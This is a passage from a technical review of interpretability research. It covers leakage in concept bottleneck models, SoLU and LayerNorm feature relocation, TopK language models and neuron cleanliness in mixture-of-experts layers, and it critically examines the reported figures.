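Both leakage scores correlated with the shortfall across many soft and logit models. The table includes an earlier measure, the oracle impurity score, which is computed by training small networks to predict each concept from the other concepts' scores.

| Data | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage | Oracle impurity |
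|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy, weakly related concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| TabularToy, strongly related concepts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites, weakly related concepts | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites, strongly related concepts | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes, weakly related concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3dshapes, strongly related concepts | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CUB (birds) | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
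| HAM10K (skin lesions) | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

The correlation was statistically significant on all eight datasets for concepts-task leakage and on five for interconcept leakage. On the skin lesions, the one medical dataset, a correlation of 0.49 means the better score accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the shortfall. Parisini and colleagues also point out that a model can leak and still perform well after interventions, although a poor result does prove that it leaks.

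### What makes concepts leak

Weak supervision is the easiest cause of leakage for a designer to change. When Parisini and colleagues strengthened concept supervision by raising λ, leakage fell but levelled off above zero. Beyond a λ of roughly 10, models began to learn the label poorly or to leak more again. Leakage levelled off at a clearly higher value for logits than for probabilities, because a logit can carry more information beyond the yes or no of a binary concept.

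Missing concepts are harder to fix. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. If the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the listed concepts covers, joint training will tend to encode that information in the existing concepts' scores. A clinician who then corrects the tumour grade may also erase the model's information about metastases. When the researchers removed a significant fraction of the concepts from five datasets, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons.

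A head that is too simple can also cause leakage. Designers like linear heads because each concept gets one readable weight, but a linear head can't learn a rule such as "exactly one of these two concepts is present". The encoder can compensate by working out the combination and writing the answer into the concept scores. The head's weights then explain only part of the prediction, because the encoder, which isn't readable, computes the rest. Leakage was higher in seven of nine comparisons when the label depended on the concepts in a non-linear way, and strong supervision generally didn't prevent it.

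Concept embedding models leak by design, since their vectors can hold almost any information as long as the probabilities are correct. On CUB, they classified species with essentially the same accuracy even after researchers removed up to 90% of the concepts. Parisini and colleagues also found a clear case of relocation in these models. As they strengthened the concept supervision, leakage disappeared from the probabilities a person inspects, but the vectors the head takes as input carried more and more information about other concepts.

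Even good performance under intervention can be misleading. Training often sets some of the probabilities to their true values at random, to prepare the model for corrections. The encoder can then learn to put more information about the label into whichever vector the true answer selects. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage, and found it on two of five datasets. In such a model, a correction can improve the prediction partly because it selects the vector with more hidden information about the label, not just because it fixes the concept.

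### A bypass that scores near zero

Both leakage scores measure only the concept layer, so they can miss information that never enters it. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, found such a case with a synthetic benchmark. They generated pictures of two fictional types of robot, Glorps and Drents, which differ in body parts such as the mouth, knees and feet. They wrote the rule that determines a robot's type from its body parts, so they knew exactly which concepts mattered. They compared a standard concept bottleneck model with three variants: a concept embedding model, a probabilistic model that treats each concept as a random vector, and an energy-based model that trains concept detection and label prediction together.

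The researchers also devised a test in which they replace a model's concept predictions with the same predictions rounded to yes or no. This leaves every yes-or-no answer unchanged, so any change in accuracy comes from removing other information the model was using.

| Model | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage | Change in accuracy with its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 points |
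| Concept embedding | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 points |
| Probabilistic | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 points |
| Energy-based | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 points |

The energy-based model has almost no leakage by either leakage score because its prediction doesn't pass through the concept list. Until somebody intervenes, it predicts the type of robot from its encoding of the image. An intervention makes it use the concepts instead, and its accuracy drops. The standard model has a milder mismatch in the opposite direction. Its concept scores carry some extra information, but rounding them changed nothing, so the head wasn't using it. The leakage figures come from a single training run, though the gap between the energy-based model and the others is large.

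The robots also show that leaked information can be present without being useful. One set of concepts covered only six of the ten foot types, and the training pictures showed only those six, so 40% of the test robots had feet that no concept described. A probe trained on robots with these undescribed feet classified them as pointed or flat from the concept embedding model's vectors with 99% accuracy. Probes trained only on the six familiar types scored between 30% and 90%. The label head, also trained only on those six types, made little use of the information.

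Label-free models, which label their own concepts, did worst in these tests. A language model typically suggests the concepts, and CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a piece of text, scores them. Skirzyński and colleagues trained models on 25 of the CUB species. Correcting every concept raised accuracy from 39.6% to 70.6% with human labels but lowered it from 84.8% to 44.5% with label-free concepts. This was one run, and some of the drop may come from the correction method, which replaces each score with an unusually high or low one. On a dataset of skin lesions, correcting up to two label-free concepts lowered accuracy from 69.7% to 60.0%, while the same corrections helped a model with clinicians' labels.

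Checking how accurately such models detect their concepts isn't enough to catch leakage. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) tested several models that learn concepts from vision-language models. They found no strong correlation between concept accuracy and concept quality, which includes freedom from leakage.

### What the remedies cost

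The most direct remedy is to make the concepts binary, so that the head can't use small shifts in their scores. Another is to penalize the extra information. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the standard loss requires each score to encode its concept but doesn't prevent it from encoding other information. Their model adds noise to each score and penalizes deviation from a fixed target, which depends only on whether the concept is truly present (+3) or absent (−3). A score that also varied with the background would miss its target more often and incur a larger penalty.

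The table reports leakage for properties deliberately left off the concept list, as the percentage of the uncertainty about them that the concept layer removed beyond what the true concepts already revealed. It then gives accuracy on the label. MPI3D contains images of simple objects, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes. The autoregressive model is a binary design in which each concept's prediction can depend on the others.

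| Model | MPI3D | CIFAR-10 | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.1 / 99.9 | 18.5 / 73.8 | 3.8 / 77.6 |
| Autoregressive, binary | 28.2 / 24.2 | 18.2 / 68.9 | 3.9 / 75.5 |
| Weak penalty | 10.7 / 92.7 | 18.0 / 72.4 | 3.4 / 78.3 |
| Medium penalty | 6.7 / 46.0 | 18.1 / 70.8 | 2.8 / 77.4 |
| Strong penalty | 0.0 / 24.9 | 17.6 / 70.5 | 2.4 / 73.5 |

On MPI3D, the penalty removed the leakage completely, and accuracy fell to about 25%, close to the binary model's result. The listed concepts probably can't support more than that, in which case the standard model got most of its 99.9% from information it wasn't supposed to have. Almudévar and colleagues therefore argue that the loss of accuracy is not a defect. On CIFAR-10, the strong penalty lowered accuracy by only three points but removed almost none of the leakage. The binary model left as much extra information in the layer before rounding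 as the standard model did, and only prevented the head from using it.

The standard model also retained information about properties unrelated to the label. This information removed 7% of the uncertainty about one such property on MPI3D and 21% on a similar dataset. Training rewarded neither hiding these properties nor discarding them. Even the weak penalty reduced both figures to zero.

Researchers disagree about whether binary concepts still leak. Parisini and colleagues hold that a hard model can't leak by definition, but their definition of a hard model includes independent training. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, cite Mahinpei and colleagues as finding that hard concepts do leak, though less than soft ones. They describe models trained on the concept and label losses together, and they define leakage differently, as I(y;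 ĉ | c), the information that the predicted concepts add about the label once the true concepts are known.

Both sides can be right. Suppose no gull or tern in a collection has black wings, but a binary detector wrongly reports them for a tenth of the gulls and none of the terns. A mistaken yes is evidence of a gull, which counts as leakage under the second definition. A head trained on predicted concepts, jointly or sequentially, can learn this pattern, but one trained only on true concepts can't. Concepts-task leakage will often miss it too, because the output of a detector that makes mistakes usually carries less information about the label overall than the true concept does.

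A third remedy gives the leftover information its own channel. In a hybrid model, the head reads the labelled scores plus a set of unlabelled activations, much like the extra channel that Chu and colleagues proposed for their maps. This side channel preserves accuracy, but Parisini and colleagues warn that the head can rely on it so heavily that the model is in effect an ordinary network with a list of concepts attached.

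### The defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that risk and argues that trying to eliminate leakage is the wrong goal. Real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete, so a model without leakage will be inaccurate, and few people will want it. The defence calls leakage benign if each concept's representation splits into a part for the concept itself, C̄ᵢ, and a remainder, Rᵢ, that satisfy two conditions:

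$$I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C), \qquad I(Y;\bar C_i\mid R_i,\hat C_{-i})\approx I(Y;C_i\mid C_{-i})$$

The left-hand condition, sufficiency, requires the remainders together to contain all the information about the label that the concepts leave out. The right-hand condition, localization, requires the concept's own part to add as much information about the label as the true concept would, given everything else. If the remainder held a copy of the concept, the concept's own part would add nothing and the condition would fail. Localization therefore tests whether the concept's information is found only in its own part, but it covers only information relevant to the label.

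Espinosa Zarlenga encourages both conditions by adding a term to the training loss that measures the error on the label when every concept has its true value. The main experiment uses CUB with only 22 of the 112 concepts. A hybrid model with 500 unlabelled activations reached 73.3% accuracy on species, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without a side channel. The two models detected concepts about equally well, and the hybrid model also did better over the whole range of interventions.

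Espinosa Zarlenga then compared how the two linear heads used the concepts, taking the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, both models shared 4.3 of the five, nearly as many as the 4.5 shared by two separately trained models with no side channel. Without the additional loss term, only 2.0 matched.

This is good evidence that the leaky model still uses its concepts sensibly, but weaker evidence that the concepts explain its predictions, because 500 small weights can together have more effect than five large ones. Accuracy was 26 points higher with the side channel, and much of that gain must come from information that the 22 concepts don't express. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete list can't fully explain a prediction in any model, leaky or not. That is debatable, because if the head receives only binary concepts, those concepts fully determine its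 prediction, even when the prediction is wrong because the list is too short.

The defence also concedes that some leaky models become almost impossible to correct when concepts are missing, and that leakage may make a model less reliable on unfamiliar data. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), which cites the defence, names another weakness in its title, interventions that correct only some of the concepts. The additional loss term assumes that somebody has corrected all of them, which people rarely have time to do. Partial corrections can hurt even when full correction helps. In the robot benchmark, the energy-based model scored 87.3% before any intervention, 85.0% after corrections to at most one concept per robot, and 91.0% after corrections to all of them. Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid model did improve with partial corrections, so the harm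 isn't inevitable, but a designer has to test for it.

### Language models with named concepts

Incomplete lists are a bigger problem with language models, since no list covers everything that text can be about. Skirzyński and colleagues describe typed decision models, which avoid a general list by asking narrow questions. A language model chooses among fixed answers to a developer's questions, such as whether an action is reversible, and a rule turns the answers into a decision. If the developer writes the rule by hand, it can't learn to exploit patterns in the answers, but the approach then only works for decisions that a handwritten rule can capture.

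The company Guide Labs built a more general version, an eight-billion-parameter language model called Steerling-8B. According to Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, the model splits its internal state into about 33,000 named concepts learned from labels, about 100,000 more discovered during training, and a residual for whatever remains. This amounts to a concept bottleneck with two side channels, one of them made up of separate concepts that people can try to name afterwards.

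The final step is linear, so the score for each possible next token is an exact sum over the three parts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calculates the contribution of a named concept i to a token y as

$$k_i\,K_i^{\top}W_y$$

where k_i is the concept's activation at that position, K_i is its direction and W_y holds the output weights for the token. The discovered concepts and the residual have matching terms. Someone can therefore rank the concepts behind a passage and see how much of it the residual produced, which the energy-based robot classifier doesn't allow.

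In Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B*, concepts supply over 84% of the contribution to each token on held-out text, leaving less than 16% for the unlabelled residual. Removing the residual had only a small effect on several standard tests. But the 84% includes both named and discovered concepts, and the discovered ones outnumber the named ones three to one, so the share that passes through named concepts alone could be much lower.

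The sum is arithmetically exact, but each activation may still carry more than its own concept. Each k_i is a continuous number, like the soft scores in the OR task, and a large network computes it from the whole preceding text. Guide Labs reports that the model detects its named concepts with a score of 96.2%, where guessing would give 50%, but accurate detection doesn't rule out leakage. Both models on 3dshapes detected their concepts perfectly, and one still lost 67 points when it received the true values. A similar test of Steerling-8B would remove the residual, replace each named activation with one of two fixed values for "present" and "absent", and measure how much worse the model predicts text.

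## An activation function that favours single neurons, and the normalization that undoes it

A designer without a list of concepts can still encourage the network to give each concept its own neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried this at Anthropic by changing a transformer's activation function. The new models' neurons looked easier to understand, and the models performed as well as ordinary ones. But the paper also contains evidence that some features had moved into activations too small for the researchers to notice, which remains the clearest documented case of relocation.

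### Making neurons compete

A feed-forward layer multiplies the residual stream by a weight matrix, applies an activation function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix to produce its output. The neurons are the values between the two matrices. Many transformers use the GeLU function, roughly x · sigmoid(1.7x), which keeps large positive values and shrinks negative ones towards zero. GeLU treats every neuron separately. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, makes the neurons in a layer compete:

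$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\cdot\mathrm{softmax}(x)_i = x_i\cdot\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

The softmax weights are positive and sum to 1, so if k neurons are equally active, none can keep more than 1/k of its value. In a layer of four neurons, (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), so a feature with its own neuron keeps almost all of its value. But (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), and a feature spread evenly over 100 neurons would keep at most 1% of its value in each. Superposition relies on spreading features across shared neurons, so SoLU should discourage it.

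In preliminary experiments, SoLU seemed to make neurons much more interpretable. It also made models perform only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller, and performance fell more in larger models. One would expect this if the features it suppressed had been useful.

### Why LayerNorm removes the penalty

Elhage and colleagues then added a LayerNorm after SoLU, hoping to correct the scale of the activations and make training easier. LayerNorm is a standard component that subtracts the average of a list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation σ (learned adjustments usually follow, which don't affect the argument):

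$$\mathrm{LN}(v) = \frac{v-\mathrm{mean}(v)}{\sigma(v)}$$

The performance penalty disappeared in models that combined SoLU with LayerNorm. Across sizes from about 10 million to 50 billion parameters, they performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size. Results on individual tasks were mostly similar too, although the SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at TriviaQA's trivia questions.

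The formula explains how LayerNorm could let the suppressed features back in. Multiplying every number in v by the same positive factor multiplies the average and the standard deviation by that factor as well, so it cancels. The sum at the bottom of the softmax is one such factor, because it is the same for every neuron in the layer. Removing it gives

$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{SoLU}(x)) = \mathrm{LN}\!\left(x\cdot\frac{e^{x}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}\right) = \mathrm{LN}(x\cdot e^{x})$$

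The table shows the effect on four neurons.

| Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 4, 0, 0) | (1.96, 1.96, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

The pattern in the activations after SoLU is fairly strong in the first row and weak in the second, but the rest of the network receives exactly the same numbers in both cases.

A model trained with x · eˣ in place of SoLU would therefore behave identically, apart from rounding. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could train such a model and switch to SoLU afterwards. The softmax denominator, through which the neurons compete, would then change only the activations that people inspect.

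LayerNorm undoes only part of the activation function's effect, because it preserves the ratios between activations, which x · eˣ exaggerates. Suppose a weak pattern occupies the second and third neurons. By itself, the input (0, 1, 1, 0) becomes (−1, 1, 1, −1) after the activation function and LayerNorm, which puts those two neurons 2 units above the fourth. If the first neuron is also strongly active, as in (4, 1, 1, 0), the gap shrinks to 0.03. A spread-out feature can therefore have a large effect only when no single neuron dominates the layer.

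Elhage and colleagues suggest that SoLU creates two tiers of features. Features in the upper tier have their own neurons and dominate whenever they are present. Those in the lower tier are spread over many neurons, and LayerNorm amplifies them when the upper tier is inactive. This amplification adjusts to each input, unlike the fixed rescaling of weights that lets a network avoid some training penalties.

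The recovered performance is only circumstantial evidence for this account. The researchers attribute at least part of the improvement to superposition, but LayerNorm may also have helped for the reason they added it. A more direct test would be to set the small activations to zero before the LayerNorm and measure how much worse the model predicts text.

### Rating 660 neurons

To find out whether the neurons had become easier to understand, Elhage and colleagues compared SoLU models, including the LayerNorm, with ordinary models at five sizes: 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. They drew 60 neurons from each model and 60 from a 16-layer control model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU, 660 in all.

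Three of the researchers rated the neurons without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, they typically saw 20 text snippets containing tokens that activated it strongly, with the activations highlighted. They had one to two minutes to look for a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. If they found one, they marked the neuron as interpretable.

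| Model size | Ordinary model | SoLU with LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

The improvement up to 40 layers is convincing because it appeared at four sizes in a blinded comparison. At 64 layers, the difference is about 25 neurons against 20, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that the largest model's neurons may represent more sophisticated concepts that take more than two minutes to recognize, but they don't rule out that SoLU works less well in very deep models.

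The control model scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models, so LayerNorm alone may account for some of the improvement. One rater found a larger effect, judging about 20% of ordinary neurons interpretable compared with 60% of SoLU neurons, and seemed less willing to overlook small activations.

These ratings measure purity only at high activations and only before the LayerNorm, and they provide no information about exclusivity.

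### Below the strongest activations

Elhage and colleagues did look at weaker activations, though less systematically. They collected examples at a range of activation levels, before and after the LayerNorm. For neurons that had seemed interpretable, many more examples didn't fit the apparent meaning after the LayerNorm than before it, especially at low activations.

One researcher then examined a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right", particularly when they describe parts of the body. The researcher sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this description. At low activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. This was an informal check of one neuron, and the researcher knew which examples came from before the LayerNorm and which from after. Still, Elhage and colleagues considered the difference too striking to be an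 artefact, and their two-tier account predicts it.

They saw SoLU partly as a practical gain, because it let them understand many more features than before. They had made almost no progress on the first feed-forward layer of ordinary models, but in SoLU models they found separate early neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. In a one-layer model, they could also check how a neuron affected the output. A neuron that fired on base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits, made random mixed-case strings more likely as the next token and common English words less likely.

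But SoLU probably made other features harder to study than in an ordinary model, and those features were essential to performance. Someone who looked only at the activations before the LayerNorm could miss them and wrongly believe they had understood the whole layer. The trade may be worthwhile for a researcher who wants examples of what a model represents, but it is a bad one for an inspector who needs to show that a dangerous concept is absent.

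Elhage and colleagues later added a note to the paper saying they had become more pessimistic about their rating method. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning at high activations would usually have one meaning overall. Further experiments made them doubt this, particularly when a designer optimizes neurons to have one meaning at high activations, and they now consider the method a poor guide for designing monosemantic models. Bricken and colleagues, from the same company, later examined features across their whole range of activation.

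### What later work found

SoLU models have helped automate the study of neurons. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) tested an algorithm for explaining neurons on a six-layer SoLU model with 3,072 neurons per layer, chosen because SoLU neurons are easier to interpret. A review, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), covers neuron graphs, built from SoLU models, that show which token sequences activate a neuron. It describes the approach as limited because few language models use SoLU and the graphs fail on more complex neurons in later layers. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that training models with different activation functions improved the scores of GPT-4's explanations.

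Models that perform equally well can still differ in what their layers contain. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, investigated this by stitching models together. They fed the residual stream from the early layers of one model into the later layers of another through a linear map, and trained only the map. The models were small, with three or four layers and 9.4 to 13 million parameters. At every layer they tried, stitching from a SoLU model into a GeLU model gave a higher loss than the reverse.

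Brown and colleagues conjecture that SoLU reduces the capacity of the hidden layers. Difficulty in training the map is unlikely to explain the result, since two copies of a SoLU model were easier to stitch together than two copies of a GeLU model. If the conjecture is right, the LayerNorm restores the whole model's performance without restoring everything an ordinary layer would carry.

A stricter constraint removes the small activations. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, trained models that keep only the 64 largest of the 1,024 or 2,048 numbers in a layer's hidden state at each token and set the rest to zero, so LayerNorm can't amplify a pattern among them. The last two layers had no such constraint, and the sparsity was introduced gradually over the first fifth of training.

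Takahashi and colleagues measured how selective a neuron was by calculating the entropy of its average activation across the vocabulary. An entropy of H corresponds to responding equally to about e^H tokens. Entropy was 9.3 to 9.5 in the early layers of ordinary 24-layer models, equivalent to 11,000 to 13,000 tokens, and 6 to 7 in the constrained layers, equivalent to about 400 to 1,100. But a neuron that responded equally to 1,000 unrelated tokens would also have an entropy of only 6.9, so a low value doesn't establish that a neuron has one meaning.

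A second measure, based on how similar a neuron's preferred tokens are, also fell, from 4.3 or 4.4 to between 3.0 and 3.7. It includes only tokens with a high average activation, so it shares a weakness with the SoLU ratings.

Takahashi and colleagues also increased the activation of single neurons while the model wrote a story. Activating a neuron they had labelled "number" more strongly produced a stream of number words, and doing the same to one labelled "science" introduced scientists into the plot. These neurons clearly influence the output, but the experiment doesn't test whether the model could still write about science without the "science" neuron.

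The constraint hurt performance substantially. The table compares 24-layer models on perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text (lower is better), and on two tests. ARC-Easy has multiple-choice science questions, on which guessing would score about 25%. In LAMBADA, the model must predict the last word of a passage.

| Width and model | Perplexity | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024, ordinary | 11.76 | 56.3% | 31.6% |
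| 1,024, TopK | 14.96 | 30.5% | 33.3% |
| 2,048, ordinary | 9.33 | 64.1% | 38.8% |
| 2,048, TopK | 11.63 | 32.6% | 35.1% |

Takahashi and colleagues conclude that the constraint doesn't materially harm performance. But both constrained models lost most of their advantage over guessing on the science questions, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Performance also suffered in SoLU without LayerNorm, when the network could no longer use its weaker activations freely.

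The model also performs better with unconstrained layers at the end. In an 8-layer model, perplexity was 16.13 with two such layers, 17.06 with one and 19.40 with none, compared with 14.67 for an ordinary model. Both measures of entropy rose sharply in the last two layers. Some of the mixed processing may have moved there, but ordinary models also have fairly high token entropy near the output, so the rise alone doesn't show that anything moved.

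Barez and colleagues conclude from SoLU that constraining one part of a network may leave the incentive to compress features intact, and they take this as a reason to constrain the whole network.

It is also less clear now that neurons need a special activation function. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the ordinary neurons of feed-forward layers are as sparse a basis for describing a model's computation as the features of sparse autoencoders. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the model's behaviour. Those neurons are few enough to study individually, but a single grammatical rule is still spread across them.

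## Whether sparse expert layers have cleaner neurons

Changing the activation function makes a layer's neurons compete, but the layer still computes all of them for every token. A mixture-of-experts layer leaves most of its neurons off for each token. If the router sends medical text to expert A and legal text to expert B, a medical feature in A and a legal feature in B can't interfere inside the layer, because neither expert uses the other's neurons. The more finely the router sorts tokens, the fewer features each expert has to represent, so training should be less likely to make unrelated concepts share a neuron.

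Under this argument, features can still share neurons if they go to the same expert. The router sends whole tokens to experts, not individual features, and a passage about medical negligence contains both features.

### Superposition in toy experts

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested the idea by extending Elhage and colleagues' toy model of superposition. Each expert has its own matrix for compressing and rebuilding the input, so features can interfere only within an expert.

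The researchers gave both kinds of model 20 features, each present in 10% of inputs and each less important than the one before. The dense model, which used its whole layer for every input, had six dimensions. The MoE model had three experts with two dimensions each, and its router picked one expert per input. The dense model represented ten features, any of which could interfere with any other. The MoE model represented eight, and interference occurred only between features in the same expert. Some interference was unavoidable, because with eight features spread across three experts, at least one expert had to represent three or more features in two dimensions.

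In a larger comparison, with 100 equally important features, Chaudhari and colleagues gave every model 20 dimensions in total and divided those of the MoE models among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense model had the most features per dimension, and the number fell as the number of experts rose. Since all three MoE models had 20 to 25% of their experts active, the decline among them reflects more and smaller experts, not sparser routing. The dense model's loss was about 0.03 to 0.08 lower, which the researchers attribute to its greater superposition, though the gap narrowed with more experts. The MoE models also used only four or five of their 20 dimensions for any one input.

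Chaudhari and colleagues call a feature monosemantic when it overlaps little with other features, even if it doesn't line up with a neuron. Their results from toy models therefore don't show that single neurons respond to only one feature.

The other concerns exclusivity. The researchers trained 100 models with ten experts each and looked for features that an expert represented without superposition. With ordinary random starting weights, 461 of the 1,000 experts had no such feature and 387 had exactly one. When that feature was the only one present, the router chose its expert 67% of the time. When other features were present too, the figure fell to 18%, not much above the 10% expected by chance. Such inputs usually went to an expert that represented the feature less cleanly or not at all.

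### Probing single neurons in language models

The main evidence from full-sized models comes from *The Expert Strikes Back*, in which Herbst, Wermter and Lee compared six MoE models with six dense ones. They used 58 concepts, including verbs, numerators in mathematical formulas, loops in computer code and words that start with a capital letter. For each concept, they proceeded as follows:

1. They collected 5,000 tokens, half of which were examples of the concept.
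2. When studying an expert, they kept only the tokens that the router sent to it.
3. They picked the k neurons whose average activation differed most between examples and non-examples, with k ranging from 1 to 64.
4. They trained a linear probe on those neurons, using three-quarters of the tokens, and scored it on the rest.
5. They repeated this for every layer, and in MoE models for every expert, and kept the best result.

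The score was F1, which combines precision (the fraction of the probe's positive answers that are right) with recall (the fraction of the real examples it finds). A perfect probe scores 1. If a probe does well at k = 1, one neuron is enough to detect the concept.

Experts often came close to their best score with a single neuron, while dense layers usually needed several. The gap was largest at k = 1 and appeared in all four categories of concept. Herbst and colleagues matched models by the number of parameters active per token. To check whether the MoE models did better only because they were larger overall, they also compared OLMoE-1B-7B with OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family with about the same total size. OLMoE did better, although OLMo-7B uses about seven times as many parameters per token.

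Scores also rose with sparser routing. Mixtral-8x7B, which activates a quarter of its experts, scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates about 6%, but higher than comparable dense models. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing itself reduces polysemanticity.

### What the selection of experts could explain

Taking the best result favours models with more parts to choose from. These figures follow from the models' published dimensions:

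| Model | Experts active per token | Parts to choose from | Neurons per part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | dense | 32 layers | 11,008 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 12.5% | 1,024 experts | 1,024 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 25% | 256 experts | 14,336 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.25% | 6,144 experts | 768 |

OLMoE has about three times as many neurons as OLMo-7B, and 32 times as many experts as OLMo-7B has MLP layers. Qwen3 has 24 times as many experts as Mixtral, so the apparent effect of routing sparsity could come partly from having more candidates.

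Small test sets make this worse. Of 5,000 tokens, an average Qwen3 expert receives about 312 and is tested on 78, while a dense layer is tested on 1,250. If every expert and dense layer had a true accuracy of 85%, the best of 6,144 experts would typically score about 97% by luck, and the best of 32 dense layers about 87%. Real experts differ in quality and their scores aren't independent, so the actual bias is unknown. Choosing the best expert on one set of tokens and scoring it on another would remove this source of error, but Herbst and colleagues describe only a split between training and test tokens.

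The router's filtering also changes the task. A neuron in a dense layer has to distinguish closing brackets from all kinds of text, whereas a neuron in an expert only has to distinguish them from the other tokens routed to that expert. This can be harder if many of those tokens are similar to closing brackets, but selecting the best expert favours the cases where it is easier. Filtering can also change the ratio of examples to non-examples. If 90% of an expert's tokens are closing brackets, a probe that always predicts a closing bracket has an F1 of 0.95, compared with 0.67 on balanced data.

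Herbst and colleagues control for active parameters and, with the OLMo pair, for total parameters. They also test on tokens the probe hasn't seen and pick the best layer for dense models too. They deliberately filter the tokens to measure what an expert represents after routing. But these choices don't correct for the number of candidates. A fairer test would score every neuron on all 5,000 tokens, counting its activation as zero whenever its expert didn't run. A neuron in an expert that receives only 30% of the closing brackets could then detect at most 30% of them.

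Even a perfect score would show only that some neuron in the model is a good detector. That neuron might also respond to rare concepts missing from the sample, and thousands of other neurons could still be polysemantic.

### Labelled experts and their effect on the output

Herbst and colleagues then treated whole experts as units. They labelled every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and three layers each of Qwen3 and ERNIE-4.5. They measured an expert's contribution by the length of the vector it added to the residual stream, including the router weight. A language model read 20 of the passages where the expert contributed most and wrote a one-sentence label. A second model then used the label to distinguish ten more such passages from ten that belonged to other experts in the same layer. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8, and those for Qwen3 often exceeded 0.9.

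Each expert's passages all came from its top 40 out of roughly 62,500, so the labels share the usual weakness of top-activating examples. Labels can also be too narrow. One low-scoring OLMoE expert completed the abbreviation "i.e." in 11 of its 20 passages, so its label described common abbreviations, but the expert also completed file paths and ordinary words such as "answers" and "jungle". The label picked out only 30% of the test passages that belonged to the expert.

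To check whether the experts affect the output, the researchers wrote test sentences from the experts' labels. Each sentence had a trigger word, where the expert should be active, and a target word that the expert should make more likely. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". They tested ten random experts in each of three OLMoE layers, with 20 sentences per expert, for 600 sentences in all. For each sentence, they estimated how much every expert in the layer directly raised the target word's score, and ranked the experts by that estimate.

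In most cases, the labelled expert ranked first or among the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, the router left it inactive 80% of the time. Both results need to be compared with a baseline. OLMoE activates only eight of its 64 experts and the other 56 contribute nothing, so any active expert that raises the target's score at all is in the top eight. At a single token, an average expert has an 87.5% chance of not being chosen, so if the control test looked only at the trigger word, 80% is no better than chance. Ranking first is much stronger evidence, since few experts would do so consistently by luck.

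This attribution method estimates an expert's direct contribution to the output but not what would happen without the expert, which ablation tests. In *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), researchers removed OLMoE's active experts in order of router weight, one layer at a time. Removing seven of the eight raised average loss by 0.02 to 0.08 in five of the six layers tested. In the last layer it rose by 0.43, mostly because of large errors on a minority of tokens. The median increase stayed below 0.02 in all six layers, so for a typical token the model can do without even a layer's most heavily weighted experts. The tokens came from ordinary Wikipedia text rather than sentences chosen to suit a particular expert, so a labelled expert could still be necessary for its own specialty. Herbst and colleagues themselves recommend checking labels by ablation.

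### Other comparisons of expert and dense layers

An experiment on chess models provides a partial check without the filtered tokens. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, trained small models on written records of games. The position of every piece is known, so they could test how well single neurons detect facts about the board. Their coverage score is the F1 of the best neuron for each fact, averaged over facts. They multiplied each activation by its expert's router weight, which makes it zero whenever the expert is inactive. A standard MoE model scored 0.424, and a dense model using the same number of parameters per token scored 0.356.

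The MoE model still had more neurons to choose from, 16,384 compared with 4,096. In a preliminary experiment in the same paper, wider dense models also scored higher, and one with 8,192 neurons reached 0.53. Having more neurons may therefore account for much of the MoE model's advantage. MoE layers might still be useful in practice, since they add neurons with little extra compute, but it would mean that routing itself doesn't make neurons cleaner.

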